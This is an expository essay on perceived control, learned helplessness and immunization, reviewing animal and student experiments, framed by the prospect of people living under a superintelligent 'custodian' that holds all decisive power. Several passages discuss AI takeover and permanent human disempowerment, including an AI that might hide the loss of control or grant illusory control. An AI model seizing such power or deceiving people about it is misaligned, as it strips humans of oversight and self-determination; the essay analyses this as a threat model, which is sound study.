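# Perceived control, learned helplessness and wellbeing: what the evidence implies for people who have lost control of their lives

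## What is control, and what would it mean to lose it to a superintelligence?

In psychology, people have control over an outcome when acting one way rather than another makes it more or less likely. Psychologists have studied the absence of control in experiments since the 1960s, first with dogs and rats and later with students and nursing home residents, and have connected it with depression, stress, illness and ageing. Writers on artificial intelligence have described a future in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at every intellectual task, keeps humanity fed, housed and safe but leaves it no real say. Nobody has lived under such an arrangement, so the nearest evidence on how people would fare comes from the psychology of control. That evidence is usable only if "control" keeps one meaning, which it seldom has. In *A guide to constructs of control*, Skinner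 (1996) sorted more than 100 related terms and separated the control people actually have from the control they perceive.

### Objective control

Objective control is the extent to which a person's acts change the probability of an outcome. The usual measure is the contingency, often written ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome given the act) − P(outcome without the act)

Zero means no control.

Learning theorists had long described their experiments only by the share of responses that brought a reward. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) put this probability and the probability of a reward without a response on the two axes of a graph. Contingency is the first probability minus the second. An animal that gets food every time it presses a lever, and never otherwise, is at (1, 0) and has a contingency of 1. If pressing brings food half the time and not pressing brings it a fifth of the time,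 the contingency is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. At (0, 1), food comes only when the animal leaves the lever alone. The contingency is −1, but the animal still has complete control because it can get food by not pressing. Along the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, pressing does not affect the chance of food. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain in *From helplessness to controllability* that the second probability is needed because an animal that noticed only what followed its own acts could not tell whether they caused an event or only coincided with it.

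Suppose meals arrive with probability 0.95 whether or not a person asks for them. The contingency of asking is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, so the person is well fed but has no control over whether meals arrive. A smallholder eats properly on 70% of days if he works his field and on 20% if he does not, so his contingency is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. He eats worse but has far more control, because the formula measures only how much a person's actions change the outcome, not how good the outcome is.

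*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* (Msetfi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) describes a small-scale version of the meals case. A phone app prompted 106 student volunteers through the day to either press a button or leave it alone. A tone then sounded 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other, whether or not they had pressed. Neither group had any control over the tone, so an accurate rating of their control would have been zero. Earlier laboratory studies had found that healthy people claim more control when an outcome is frequent, which suggests that people can mistake getting an outcome often for having control over it.

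Maier and Seligman call an outcome uncontrollable only when no response the subject makes changes its probability. Someone who cannot hasten a meal by asking might still stop it by sending it back. Control also depends on the outcome in question, since a person may have no control over whether a meal comes but full control over whether to eat it.

Choosing is also not the same as controlling. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) uses the case of a child who picks one of two closed hands. If only one hand hides a candy, the pick decides what the child gets. If both do, the child still chooses, but the choice changes nothing. When the child doesn't know which hand holds the candy, the chance of getting it is the same for either hand, so the contingency formula gives zero even though the pick settles the result. Cramer and colleagues therefore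 count how many pairs of options lead to different outcomes. They told students that picking a letter would set the length of a boring task. With two letters to choose from, students rated their control at about 26 out of 100 when the letters stood for different lengths, and at 3 to 13 when they stood for the same length. With three or more options, the difference disappeared. Cramer and colleagues read the 26 as an underestimate, since by their count the students had complete control, but by the contingency formula it is an overestimate. The formula seems the better guide here, because a blind pick affects what happens without letting anyone steer towards what they want.

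Control can also depend on the resources a person can invest. *The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2026) calls control elastic when more effort, time or money increases it. A cyclist can shorten a commute by pedalling harder, but a bus passenger gains nothing by paying the fare twice. In the paper's online treasure hunt, 514 people visited planets where they tried to board a vehicle of their choice. On some planets one ticket reliably got them aboard, on others they needed extra tickets, and on the rest they seldom succeeded however many they bought. Players bought more extra tickets where these helped. A person may therefore have little control because they are too poor to buy more, or because no amount of money would increase it, and their present actions could have the same effect on outcomes in both cases.

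### Perceived control and the ideas near it

Perceived control is a person's belief about how much their actions affect what happens to them. Lachman, Neupert and Agrigoroaei (2011), in *The Relevance of Control Beliefs for Health and Aging*, point out that this belief may be inaccurate, and that researchers often do not know how much control their subjects really have. The belief has at least two parts: a sense of one's own ability, and a sense of the constraints that prevent that ability from making a difference.

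Many surveys measure a slightly different concept, locus of control, which is a person's general expectation that outcomes depend on themselves (internal) or on chance or other people (external). Lachman and colleagues object that the scale conflates where a cause lies with whether anyone can do anything about it. A person's genes, for example, are internal but can't be changed. A lawyer is external to the client, but the client may still achieve a lot by having the lawyer carry out their instructions. Psychologists call this proxy control, which means getting what one wants through a more powerful agent acting on one's behalf.

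Self-efficacy, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is the belief that one can carry out the behaviour an outcome requires. Haidt and Rodin (1999), in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges*, distinguish it from a belief about contingency, which concerns whether the outcome depends on behaviour at all. A student may be certain that passing depends on studying and equally certain of being unable to study. Training can help that student, but it does nothing for someone whose outcome really does not depend on behaviour.

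Predictability is harder to separate from control, because people who control an event usually know it is coming. Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, separated the two using heat on the forearm. Participants either chose the intensity of the next stimulus, had a computer choose it and tell them, or had the computer choose it without telling them. Among the 59 people in the brain-scanning study, the mildest heat averaged 9.4 on a 100-point pain scale when participants had chosen it, 12.2 when the computer had announced it and 18.5 when it came unannounced. Most of that difference came from knowing the intensity in advance. At the highest intensity the order reversed, and chosen heat hurt slightly more. An earlier sample of 54 showed no clear difference between choosing and being told. Participants also had limited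 control, since they had to take each intensity five times per run and could choose only the order.

People enjoy choosing for its own sake. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which humans and animals prefer to have a choice even when choosing takes more effort and doesn't improve the outcome. The paper traces perceived control to the opportunity to choose, the rate of reward, and contingency, which is how much outcomes depend on what one does. Someone reliably served from a long menu of interchangeable dishes has plenty of choice and reward but no contingency, because the meal is equally good whatever they order.

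### When belief and fact disagree

| | Believes control is present | Believes control is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Real control present** | Accurate confidence: a driver steering on a dry road | Helplessness despite real control: a dog lying still beside a barrier it could jump |
| **Real control absent** | Illusion of control: a gambler who rolls the dice softly to get a low number | Accurate recognition: an airline passenger in turbulence |

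People have an illusion of control when they believe they have more influence over an outcome than they do. This belief need not come from vanity. In the experiments reported in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often claimed to have caused events they had not influenced, but they did so when their actions happened to coincide with the events.

The dog in the table comes from the work that introduced learned helplessness, the field's best-known idea. Learned helplessness is the passivity, with related deficits, that follows uncontrollable events but not identical controllable ones. To isolate the effect of control, experimenters pair a subject that can control the events with a yoked subject, which receives the same events but cannot affect them. Dogs that had received shocks they could not stop later failed to escape from a box where jumping would have ended the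 shock. Maier and Seligman's original explanation, which both have since revised, was that the dogs had correctly learned that they could not control the shocks in the first apparatus, then wrongly expected the same in the box.

Accurate recognition may not be the healthy counterpart of that error, because the depressive realism hypothesis is that depressed people judge their own control more accurately than others do. Any one person will also be in all four cells at once, for different outcomes.

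### Custody by a superintelligence

Much of the writing on catastrophic AI concerns extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people might "remain numerous and materially prosperous" but lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not qualify so long as people can still revise the rules or take the decisions back. The paper analyses permanent disempowerment as a possibility, while *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls it a likely result of the present course of AI development, though people could still have any quality of life that fairly modest resources allow. Older versions of the idea appear in a list of futures by the physicist Max Tegmark, repeated in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient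 ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026). They include a benevolent dictator that governs people for their own benefit and a zookeeper that keeps some of them alive and, to an extent, cared for.

A custodian is a superintelligent AI that keeps people alive and provides for them while holding all decisive power over their lives.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that are a foregone conclusion. This exclusion serves the same purpose as the second term in the contingency formula, since a person who wants a meal and gets the one that was coming anyway has not controlled the outcome. They add that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

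The reverse could happen under a custodian. Suppose people who ask for dessert get it with probability 0.9, and people who don't ask get it with probability 0.1. Asking has a contingency of 0.8, so people have a lot of control over whether they get dessert. But if nothing anyone does changes the chance that the custodian keeps this policy next year, the contingency for the policy itself is zero. People would have proxy control only as long as the custodian chose to grant it.

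In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales makes a related distinction between "power over" and "power to". Chin and colleagues list the mechanisms of disempowerment that Bales discusses, and two of them describe custody directly: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Incapacitation, the undermining of people's power to acquire desirable things, is a more awkward fit, because people still receive those things but have lost the power to get them by their own acts.

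### How one custody could differ from another

People care whether an outcome is welcome, but the contingency formula doesn't account for this. Experiments on helplessness have mostly used shocks, loud noise and unsolvable problems, whereas a superintelligent custodian would mostly supply noncontingent rewards, which arrive whatever the recipient does. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* allows that an uncontrollable environment may be benign for a while, but holds that people need control to respond to new threats and opportunities. A custodian able to deal with every threat would remove that reason for wanting control. It would still be an open question whether people need control for anything besides its results.

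Custody could also reach more or less deeply into ordinary life. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who, tired of deciding, let an AI choose their dinner, their vote, their partner and their job. A lighter custodian would keep decisive power and take over the vote, but leave people their other choices. This lighter kind fits the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), which holds that almost all individuals already have little influence over civilisation, so an AI-managed world might make little practical difference to them. This is close to right for a single person's contingency, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. But millions of votes together do decide it, and custody would take that influence from voters as a group.

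The loss of control would also be permanent. A patient under anaesthetic gives up all control for an afternoon and expects it back, but the people whom Sienicki and Sienicki describe would have no good reason to expect that. Permanence would also affect generations differently. Reactance is the motivation to regain a freedom that has been threatened or removed, and immunization is protection against later helplessness by an earlier experience of control. Both ideas apply most readily to people who had run their own affairs before the custodian came, since their grandchildren would have no remembered freedom to miss and no earlier experience of control to draw on.

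Whether everyone shares the loss of control matters because people compare themselves with others. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes a world where a few actors hold power over nearly everyone else from one where every actor loses influence at once. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between personal helplessness, the belief that others could affect the outcome but oneself cannot, and universal helplessness, the belief that nobody could. Life under a custodian that treated all humans alike would fit the description of universal helplessness, but if the custodian took advice from a favoured few, everyone else would be left with personal helplessness.

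People might also not know that they had lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. Parliaments would still sit and citizens would still vote, but no vote would change anything important. Citizens who believed their votes mattered would be under an illusion of control. Seeing through it would make their beliefs accurate but would not give them back control. The custodian could tell them the truth or hide it. It could also give them real control over small matters and let them infer that they controlled large ones too.

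## What does uncontrollable harm do to animals and people in experiments?

Research on helplessness began with an experiment that went wrong. In the mid-1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students in Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, were testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid pain. They planned to pair a signal with electric shocks and then teach the same dogs to avoid shock in a different apparatus. *From Helplessness to Hope* (Maier, Peterson and Schwartz, 2000) reports that the dogs often failed at the second stage, and many did not even escape a shock once it had started. The researchers solved the problem by reversing the two stages. Two other graduate students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, thought the dogs' failure was more interesting than the theory.

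### The dog experiments

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, gave dogs the shocks without the signal. Each dog hung in a cloth hammock with its legs through four holes, and electrodes on its hind feet delivered shocks that it could neither avoid nor end. A day later the dog went into a shuttle box, which has two compartments with a shoulder-high barrier between them. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier in time, or end it by jumping later. If it stayed put, the shock lasted 50 seconds.

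One of eight dogs with no earlier shocks never jumped the barrier to escape the shock, compared with five of eight that had received 64 shocks of five seconds each. Among dogs given shorter shocks on two other schedules, three of eight and four of eight never escaped. The previously shocked dogs that failed to escape barked and ran about at first, as dogs normally do, but soon fell silent and stayed where they were until the current stopped. They were able to jump the barrier, since some of them crossed it between trials.

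To test whether the dogs had simply got used to shock, Overmier and Seligman raised the current in the box by about 40% for another eight dogs. These dogs still escaped less often than unshocked ones. Only two of the eight never escaped, compared with five at the lower current, so the stronger shock may have helped a little. The difference in total failures was not statistically significant, but with groups of eight a real difference could easily be missed. The dogs might also have learned to tense their muscles in the hammock in a way that eased the pain and later interfered with jumping. To rule this out, Overmier and Seligman paralysed eight dogs with curare during the shocks. Three of them later never escaped, whereas all eight dogs that had curare without shocks escaped at least once.

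No dog had any control in the hammock, so the shocks alone could have done the damage, and these results couldn't show that control mattered. (Maier and colleagues credit this paper with comparing escapable and inescapable shock, but the next paper made that comparison.) *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group could end each of 64 shocks by pressing a panel beside their heads. Yoked dogs received the same series of shocks, but their panels did nothing. The third group had no shocks in the hammock. All three groups then had ten trials in the shuttle box.

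| Experience in the hammock | Dogs failing on nine or ten trials | Mean failures out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shock they could end | 0 of 8 | 2.6 |
| Same shock, no control (yoked) | 6 of 8 | 7.3 |
| No shock | 1 of 8 | 2.3 |

The yoked dogs received as much shock as the escape dogs, so pain, fatigue or injury from the current cannot explain why the yoked dogs did so much worse. Without the unshocked dogs as a baseline, the gap could have been explained by practice at ending shocks making the escape dogs unusually good at it.

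The matching was not perfect. Seligman and Maier set the length of each yoked shock to the escape group's average for that trial, whereas later experimenters paired animals one to one. Seligman and Maier also discarded two dogs that never learned to press the panel. This might have removed slow learners from the escape group alone, though one of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box. Even with exact matching, only the dog that ends the shock can tell when it will stop.

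Between 1965 and 1969 the researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock, and the basic effect held up. Maier and Seligman report that about two thirds became helpless and the rest escaped as well as normal dogs, with none in between. About 5% of dogs with no prior shock also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that these differences came from the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory.

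### The three deficits

In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman sorted the effects of uncontrollable events into motivational, cognitive and emotional deficits.

The motivational deficit is that the animal stops trying. Other researchers had found it in cats, goldfish and mice, but it was harder to show in rats. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), inescapable shock impaired rats that had to press a bar three times to end a later shock, but not rats that had to press it once. The deficit also spread to situations without shock. Rats that have learned to run to a box for food normally leave the box if the food stops coming, but rats that had received inescapable shock stayed in it.

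The cognitive deficit is difficulty noticing that an action has worked. A dog that hasn't been shocked before may sit through the first few shocks, but once it happens to jump, it jumps on nearly every later trial. About a third of the dogs previously given inescapable shocks also made a successful jump early on, but then went back to taking the shock. Students showed a similar pattern in a timed card-sorting task where the experimenter secretly decided when they succeeded. Those who had earlier heard noise they couldn't stop barely changed their estimate of their chances after each success or failure, as though the result had nothing to do with their skill.

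The evidence for an emotional deficit was more mixed. In an early study, four "executive" monkeys that could prevent shocks by pressing a lever developed stomach ulcers and died, while their four yoked partners did not. But the experimenters had chosen the four monkeys that started pressing first as executives, and these may already have been the most excitable. When Jay Weiss repeated the design with randomly assigned rats, those with control had fewer and milder ulcers than the yoked ones.

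One study came close to removing control without adding any harm. Stroebel trained rhesus monkeys to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and also controlled noise, light and mild shocks. He then withdrew the lever so that they could see it but not press it, and gave them no further stressors. The monkeys responded frantically at first, then became listless. Their fur grew matted, three of them pulled out their hair, and two spent hours catching imaginary insects. There was no yoked group, so captivity or the monkeys' earlier experiences may have contributed to the breakdown.

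Maier and Seligman proposed that the animal expects to have no control the next time either. This would explain the first two deficits, because an animal with that expectation has less reason to act and is slower to connect an action with relief when the action does work. Seligman extended the theory to emotion, proposing that fear lasts until the animal learns whether it has control, and gives way to depression if it learns that it has none. The theory also suggested a cure. Experimenters dragged three chronically helpless dogs back and forth across the box on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. After 20 to 50 crossings, each dog began to jump on its own, and the recovery lasted.

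Critics replied that inescapable shock might deplete brain chemicals needed for movement, leaving the animal too sluggish to escape regardless of what it had learned. Almost every test required the animal to move, so experimenters couldn't tell poor learning from reduced movement. Later experimenters devised a task in which the animal escaped by holding still. Maier and colleagues report that animals that had received uncontrollable shock kept moving and so failed to learn, which sluggishness can't explain. Further work suggested that these animals paid less attention to their own actions and more to outside cues, and they learned better than normal animals when a task depended on such cues.

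### Students, noise and unsolvable problems

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the dog experiment for 96 psychology students. In the first stage, two groups heard a loud tone of 110 decibels thirty times through headphones. One group could stop it by pressing a button, while the other had a button that did nothing. A third group skipped this stage. All three groups then used a human version of the shuttle box, where they could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct end, which alternated from trial to trial. Students whose button had not worked failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those with a working button and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

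Students' beliefs about control also affected how well they did. Hiroto told half the students that the second task depended on skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. The skill group prevented the tone from starting on about six trials and the chance group on about three, although the task was the same. Students with an internal locus of control did better than those with an external one by a similar margin. Neither factor changed how often students failed to stop the tone at all.

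Hiroto did not match the groups' exposure to noise. Students without control heard five seconds of it per trial, while those with a working button heard 1.4 seconds on average. Both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant, which makes extra stress a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, corrected this by giving each set of students tones of identical length. They also tested whether helplessness would carry over between very different tasks. In the first stage, students either heard a noise or were given puzzles in which they had to work out which feature of a pattern, such as its colour or border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. For the helplessness groups, the noise was inescapable, or the experimenter said "correct" and "incorrect" on a fixed schedule whatever they answered. In the second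 stage, students were given either the knob box or twenty anagrams. Each of the four combinations was a separate experiment, with eight students in each group.

Hiroto and Seligman found that unsolvable puzzles made students worse at escaping noise, and inescapable noise made them worse at anagrams. The noise group solved fewer anagrams and took longer over them, but it was not reliably slower to notice that the letters were always scrambled in the same order. The effect of unsolvable puzzles on anagrams should have been the easiest to show, but it was not significant until the researchers repeated the experiment with four unsolvable problems instead of three. The study used small groups and one-tailed tests for its main predictions, so the results are better evidence that helplessness can spread from one task to another than of how reliably it does.

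These students also may not have been helpless in the way the dogs were. Experimenters told the inescapable-noise group that they could do something to stop the tone, and a red light came on each time they failed. A comparison group heard the same tones and had no control either, but was told only to sit and listen. These students later did about as well as those who had been able to stop the noise. Uncontrollable noise was therefore not enough to cause the deficit seen in the students who had also tried and failed to stop it.

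*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) narrows the cause further, concluding that failure impairs people only when it lowers their belief in their own competence. Depressed students in the experiment improved strikingly when they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead. Dogs given shocks presumably don't judge their own competence, so this explanation may not apply to them.

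Hiroto and Seligman also found no difference between groups in how hard students said they had tried, at either stage, although the theory predicts that helpless people try less. Some psychologists argued that people in these experiments keep testing wrong hypotheses rather than becoming passive. In *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, feedback unrelated to performance raised students' anxiety, depression and hostility but did not impair their performance on the next task. Hiroto and Seligman noted that their students saw both stages as parts of one experiment, and that nobody knew whether any helplessness persisted outside the laboratory.

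### The theory reversed

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory had been backwards. Prolonged harm produces passivity without the animal having to learn anything about control. But an animal can learn that it does have control, and this learning switches the passivity off. Both theories predict that, of the three groups of dogs, only the yoked group will fail. The old theory attributes this to something harmful the yoked dogs learned, while the new one holds that the escape dogs learned something protective.

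The evidence comes from rats. In the procedure Baratta and colleagues describe, each rat sits in a small box with a wheel in front of it and electrodes on its tail. One rat can end each shock by turning the wheel. Its yoked partner receives identical shocks, but its wheel does nothing. A third rat receives no shocks.

The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of roughly 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem. About a third of them release serotonin, a chemical messenger, into other parts of the brain. Serotonin increases fear when it acts in the amygdala and inhibits escape when it acts in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region. Uncontrollable shock activates the serotonin cells intensely and leaves them oversensitive for several days, so that even five minutes with an unfamiliar young rat causes a large release of serotonin. Destroying the nucleus, or quietening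 its serotonin cells during the shocks, prevents the later passivity, and activating those cells with a drug produces passivity without any shock.

The raphe nucleus probably cannot detect control, because it is small and lacks the inputs that would carry information about movement and touch. Several other regions excite it during shock, but they do so equally whether or not the rat has control. The difference comes from the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. When a male rat learns that turning the wheel ends the shock, prelimbic neurons that project to the raphe nucleus become active. There they excite local inhibitory cells, which suppress the serotonin neurons even though the shock continues to excite the raphe nucleus.

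Maier's group tested this account by switching off the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that could end the shocks. These rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as any others, so they had the same control over the shocks. Yet their serotonin cells responded as if they had no control, and they later failed to escape in the shuttle box. Switching off the cortex made no difference to yoked or unshocked rats. If the cortex had to detect uncontrollability before passivity could set in, silencing it should have helped the yoked rats escape.

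In the reverse experiment, Maier's group used a drug to activate the same region in yoked rats during shocks that the rats could not affect. This blunted their serotonin response, and they escaped well the next time they had the chance. The treatment also protected them against the effects of later inescapable shock, but activating the region without shock did not.

Rats with control became helpless when the cortex was silent, while rats were protected even without control when the cortex was active. In these male rats, later behaviour depended on the activity that control normally produces, and that activity could occur without control. The experiment doesn't show that the drug gave the yoked rats an illusion of control, because rats can't report their beliefs and the drug may have worked without any belief.

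### What control did not change

Control protects rats from some effects of shock but not others. It prevents passivity and exaggerated fear, which depend on the circuits that the prefrontal cortex inhibits. But Baratta and colleagues report that stress hormones rise as much, and for as long, in rats that can end the shocks as in those that can't. Heart rate, other automatic bodily responses and many immune responses also show no benefit from control. Both groups run less on an exercise wheel, and both lose some of their preference for sugared water, which researchers often take as a sign of reduced pleasure. Control therefore doesn't make a shock milder in general.

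The passivity is often short-lived as well. Overmier and Seligman tested separate groups of dogs at different delays after the shocks. Half the dogs tested after 24 hours never escaped, compared with one in eight of those tested after 48 hours, about the same as among dogs that had not been shocked beforehand. The original theory could not easily explain this, since an animal that has learned it is powerless has no obvious reason to forget it in two days. According to the newer theory, uncontrollable shock releases so much serotonin within the raphe nucleus that the receptors that normally restrain its cells become desensitised, and the passivity fades as these receptors recover over a few days.

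But helplessness can last longer than two days. When Seligman and Maier retested their six helpless dogs a week after the first test, five still failed on every trial. The first test may have prolonged the helplessness by leading the dogs to associate their fear with the box itself. Maier and Seligman also report lasting helplessness in dogs that had several sessions of inescapable shock, and in dogs raised in cages with little experience of controlling anything. In some early experiments, rats had not recovered after a week.

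The most serious limit is that control did not protect female rats. Until recently, nearly all of this research used males. When Maier and Baratta's laboratory in Colorado tested females, the females learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but afterwards they were as fearful and as poor at escaping as their yoked partners. Their serotonin cells responded just as strongly with control as without it.

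The reason seems to be how they learned. An animal can act because it has learned that the action produces a result, which is called goal-directed learning, or it can respond to a cue out of habit, whether or not the action still works. Each depends on a different part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. During escapable shock, male rats used the goal-directed part and females mainly used the habit part. Blocking chemical signalling in the goal-directed part removed the protection that control gave males, although they kept turning the wheel. In females, dopamine release in the prelimbic cortex lasted longer during the shocks. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, the females shifted to goal-directed learning and control began to protect them.

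Turning a wheel that works is therefore not enough in either sex. Nobody knows whether women and men differ in the same way. The student experiments included both, but they measured performance on tones and puzzles, not which kind of learning people used.

### From rats to people

Not everyone accepts the reversal. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, argues that the evidence is still insufficient to deny that helplessness is learned. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, still gives the older description, in which an animal that repeatedly fails to cope may learn that further effort is useless.

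The student experiments give some reason for caution about applying the rat mechanism to people. If passivity is the brain's default response to prolonged harm, it should take some harm to trigger it. Hiroto and Seligman's unsolvable puzzles involved only failure and frustration, with no shock or noise, yet they made students worse at escaping a tone later. Students who merely listened to the tones had more of the unpleasant stimulus but showed no deficit. The tones were mild, with average ratings between 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, so this was hardly a test of prolonged harm. Still, the students given puzzles seem more likely to have inferred something from failing than to have reacted automatically to pain. The effect in students may therefore differ from the one in rats, although both are called learned helplessness.

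Recent human experiments have mostly tested narrower questions. The 2025 heat experiments by Habermann and Büchel suggest that part of the benefit of control in yoked experiments could come from predictability, but they measured pain, not later passivity. In the 2026 online treasure hunt by Solomyak and colleagues, players adjusted their spending to each planet instead of giving up everywhere, whereas a helpless dog still gave up after it moved from the hammock to the box. But the players risked only a poor score, and neither study exposed people to the severe, prolonged harm that makes rats passive.

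## Does earlier experience of mastery protect against later helplessness?

About a third of the dogs in the early experiments did not become helpless after inescapable shock, perhaps because they had learned to control things before they reached the laboratory. Seligman and Maier showed in 1967 that such experience could protect a dog, an effect they called immunization. As Maier and Seligman recount, they gave some dogs ten escape trials in the shuttle box before the usual inescapable shocks in the hammock. When these dogs returned to the box, they escaped normally.

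Dogs that had earlier received inescapable shock in the box did as badly in the final test as dogs without the preparation, so earlier shock did not help by itself. In the hammock, the immunized dogs pressed the panels more often than dogs with no earlier shock, although pressing did nothing.

Maier and Seligman later acknowledged a flaw in the experiment. The dogs had practised the same jump they were later tested on, so that practice might have protected them, rather than the experience of control. Maier and Rhoades tested these explanations separately in rats. One group learned to end shocks by turning a wheel with their paws, which gave them no practice at running across a box. After receiving inescapable shocks in a tube, these rats escaped from the shuttle box better than rats that had received the same shocks but had never had control. However, the protection was incomplete, whereas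 dogs that had practised the jump itself did as well as dogs that had never received inescapable shocks.

### Protection after a week and in adulthood

Later experimenters left a week between controllable and inescapable shocks. In *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex* (Christianson, Flyer-Adams and colleagues, 2014), male rats first received 100 tail shocks that they could end by turning a wheel, and then 100 inescapable shocks in a different apparatus. The day after the inescapable shocks, each rat spent three minutes with an unfamiliar young rat and then went into a shuttle box, where it usually had to cross twice to end a shock. Rats that had received only the inescapable shocks mostly failed to escape and showed little interest in the young rat. Those that had controlled the first shocks escaped quickly and explored the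 young rat as much as they had before the experiment. Christianson and colleagues note that a first session of inescapable shock gives no such protection, so exposure to shock alone does not explain the result.

Earlier control also protects against other kinds of stress. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats controlled shocks a week before social defeat, in which a dominant rat attacked and subdued them. The two sessions took place on different floors of the building, with different experimenters, to minimise shared cues. Like inescapable shock, defeat normally makes rats slow to escape shock and raises serotonin release in the dorsal raphe nucleus. Earlier control prevented both effects. In another experiment, rats that had controlled shocks in adolescence, at 35 days old, were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. The protection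 can therefore last much longer than the passivity it prevents, which often fades within two or three days.

Control may even make rats more persistent. Baratta and colleagues put rats in small groups on a cold floor with a warm spot big enough for only one. A week after the shock sessions, rats that had controlled the shocks pushed others off the spot more often and held it for longer. Yoked rats did no better or worse than unshocked ones.

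Immunization has not always transferred so broadly. Troisi and colleagues (1991) gave rats a warning signal before each shock and found immunization only when a light was the signal in both sessions. When a tone signalled the controllable shocks and a light signalled the inescapable ones, earlier control did not protect the rats.

Measurements of stress hormones also show a more modest benefit. Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, measured corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, in groups of eight. In the first session, rats received shock they could control, shock they could not control, or no shock. A week later, all of them received inescapable shock. Immediately afterwards, corticosterone in males averaged 39.9 micrograms per decilitre in those that had lacked control in the first session, 30.7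 in those that had had control and 28.3 in those that had not been shocked. The last two figures did not differ reliably. Control had prevented the first session from making the rats more reactive to later shock, but it had not made them less reactive than rats with no earlier shock.

Baratta and colleagues report no behavioural immunization in females, which mostly learn to turn the wheel out of habit. The hormone results from Levy and colleagues are less clear. Females averaged 40.2 after an earlier session without control and 28.0 after one with control. This difference was in the same direction as in males, but neither it nor the difference between the sexes was statistically significant. With eight animals per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect in females.

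### What protection requires

Inescapable shock does not normally activate the pathway through which the prelimbic cortex inhibits the raphe nucleus. Baratta and colleagues found that it did activate this pathway in rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier, as if the brain were responding to an uncontrollable event as a controllable one. Silencing the pathway during either the earlier or the later shocks abolished the protection, so the prelimbic cortex has to be active both when the rat has control and when it later loses it.

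To protect the rat later, the first session must also physically change its brain. When researchers blocked the making of new proteins in the prefrontal cortex after the controllable shocks, the rats kept the immediate benefits of control but had no protection later. Long-term memories also depend on new proteins, which suggests that immunization is a form of learning. When Christianson and colleagues blocked receptors involved in forming memories, rats treated in the prelimbic cortex lost all the protection. Rats treated in the neighbouring infralimbic cortex still escaped well but lost interest in the young rat. Immunization can therefore protect against one effect of helplessness without protecting against another.

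The rat must also have learned to control the shock as a goal-directed act rather than a habit. Practice tends to turn goal-directed acts into habits, and recent stress also makes learning more habitual. If people resemble rats in this respect, years of successful routine might protect them less than a shorter period of working out what their actions could change. Baratta and colleagues draw a similar lesson for parents and therapists, though they call this extrapolation from rat brains speculative. They suggest that a child with a bad grade needs to work out whether the cause was too little effort, too little talent or an unfair test, which no single habit can do.

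Activating the prefrontal cortex with a drug protected rats only when it coincided with shocks, so some researchers suggest that a person who experiences only positive events may be impossible to immunize. But giving a drug to an undisturbed rat is not much like letting it master something pleasant. In *Immunization and helplessness phenomena in the rat in a nonaversive situation* (1977), rats that first met a soluble problem were less impaired by a later insoluble one, even though the experiment used no aversive stimulation. Ly and colleagues cite evidence that young primates with control over rewards later coped more actively with stress. Immunization may still require some difficulty, since even a soluble problem involves mistakes, but the difficulty need not be painful.

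The prefrontal account may not explain every case of immunization, because Brown, Howe and Jones reported the effect in 1990 in cockroaches, which have no prefrontal cortex.

### Does easy success protect people?

Human experiments usually have three stages. Students first work on problems they can solve or noise they can stop, then do a task whose outcome they cannot control, and finally take a test such as anagrams. Several experiments in the 1970s found that the first stage reduced or removed the drop in test performance that the uncontrollable task otherwise caused. Eckelman and Dyck found in 1979 that this protection depended on how similar the tasks were, but not on how similar the settings were.

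Jones, Nation and Massad (1977) varied the share of problems that students could solve in the first stage. Students who succeeded half the time resisted helplessness later, but those who succeeded every time did not. This counts against the explanation that people are protected because they expect to have control, since unbroken success should then protect them best.

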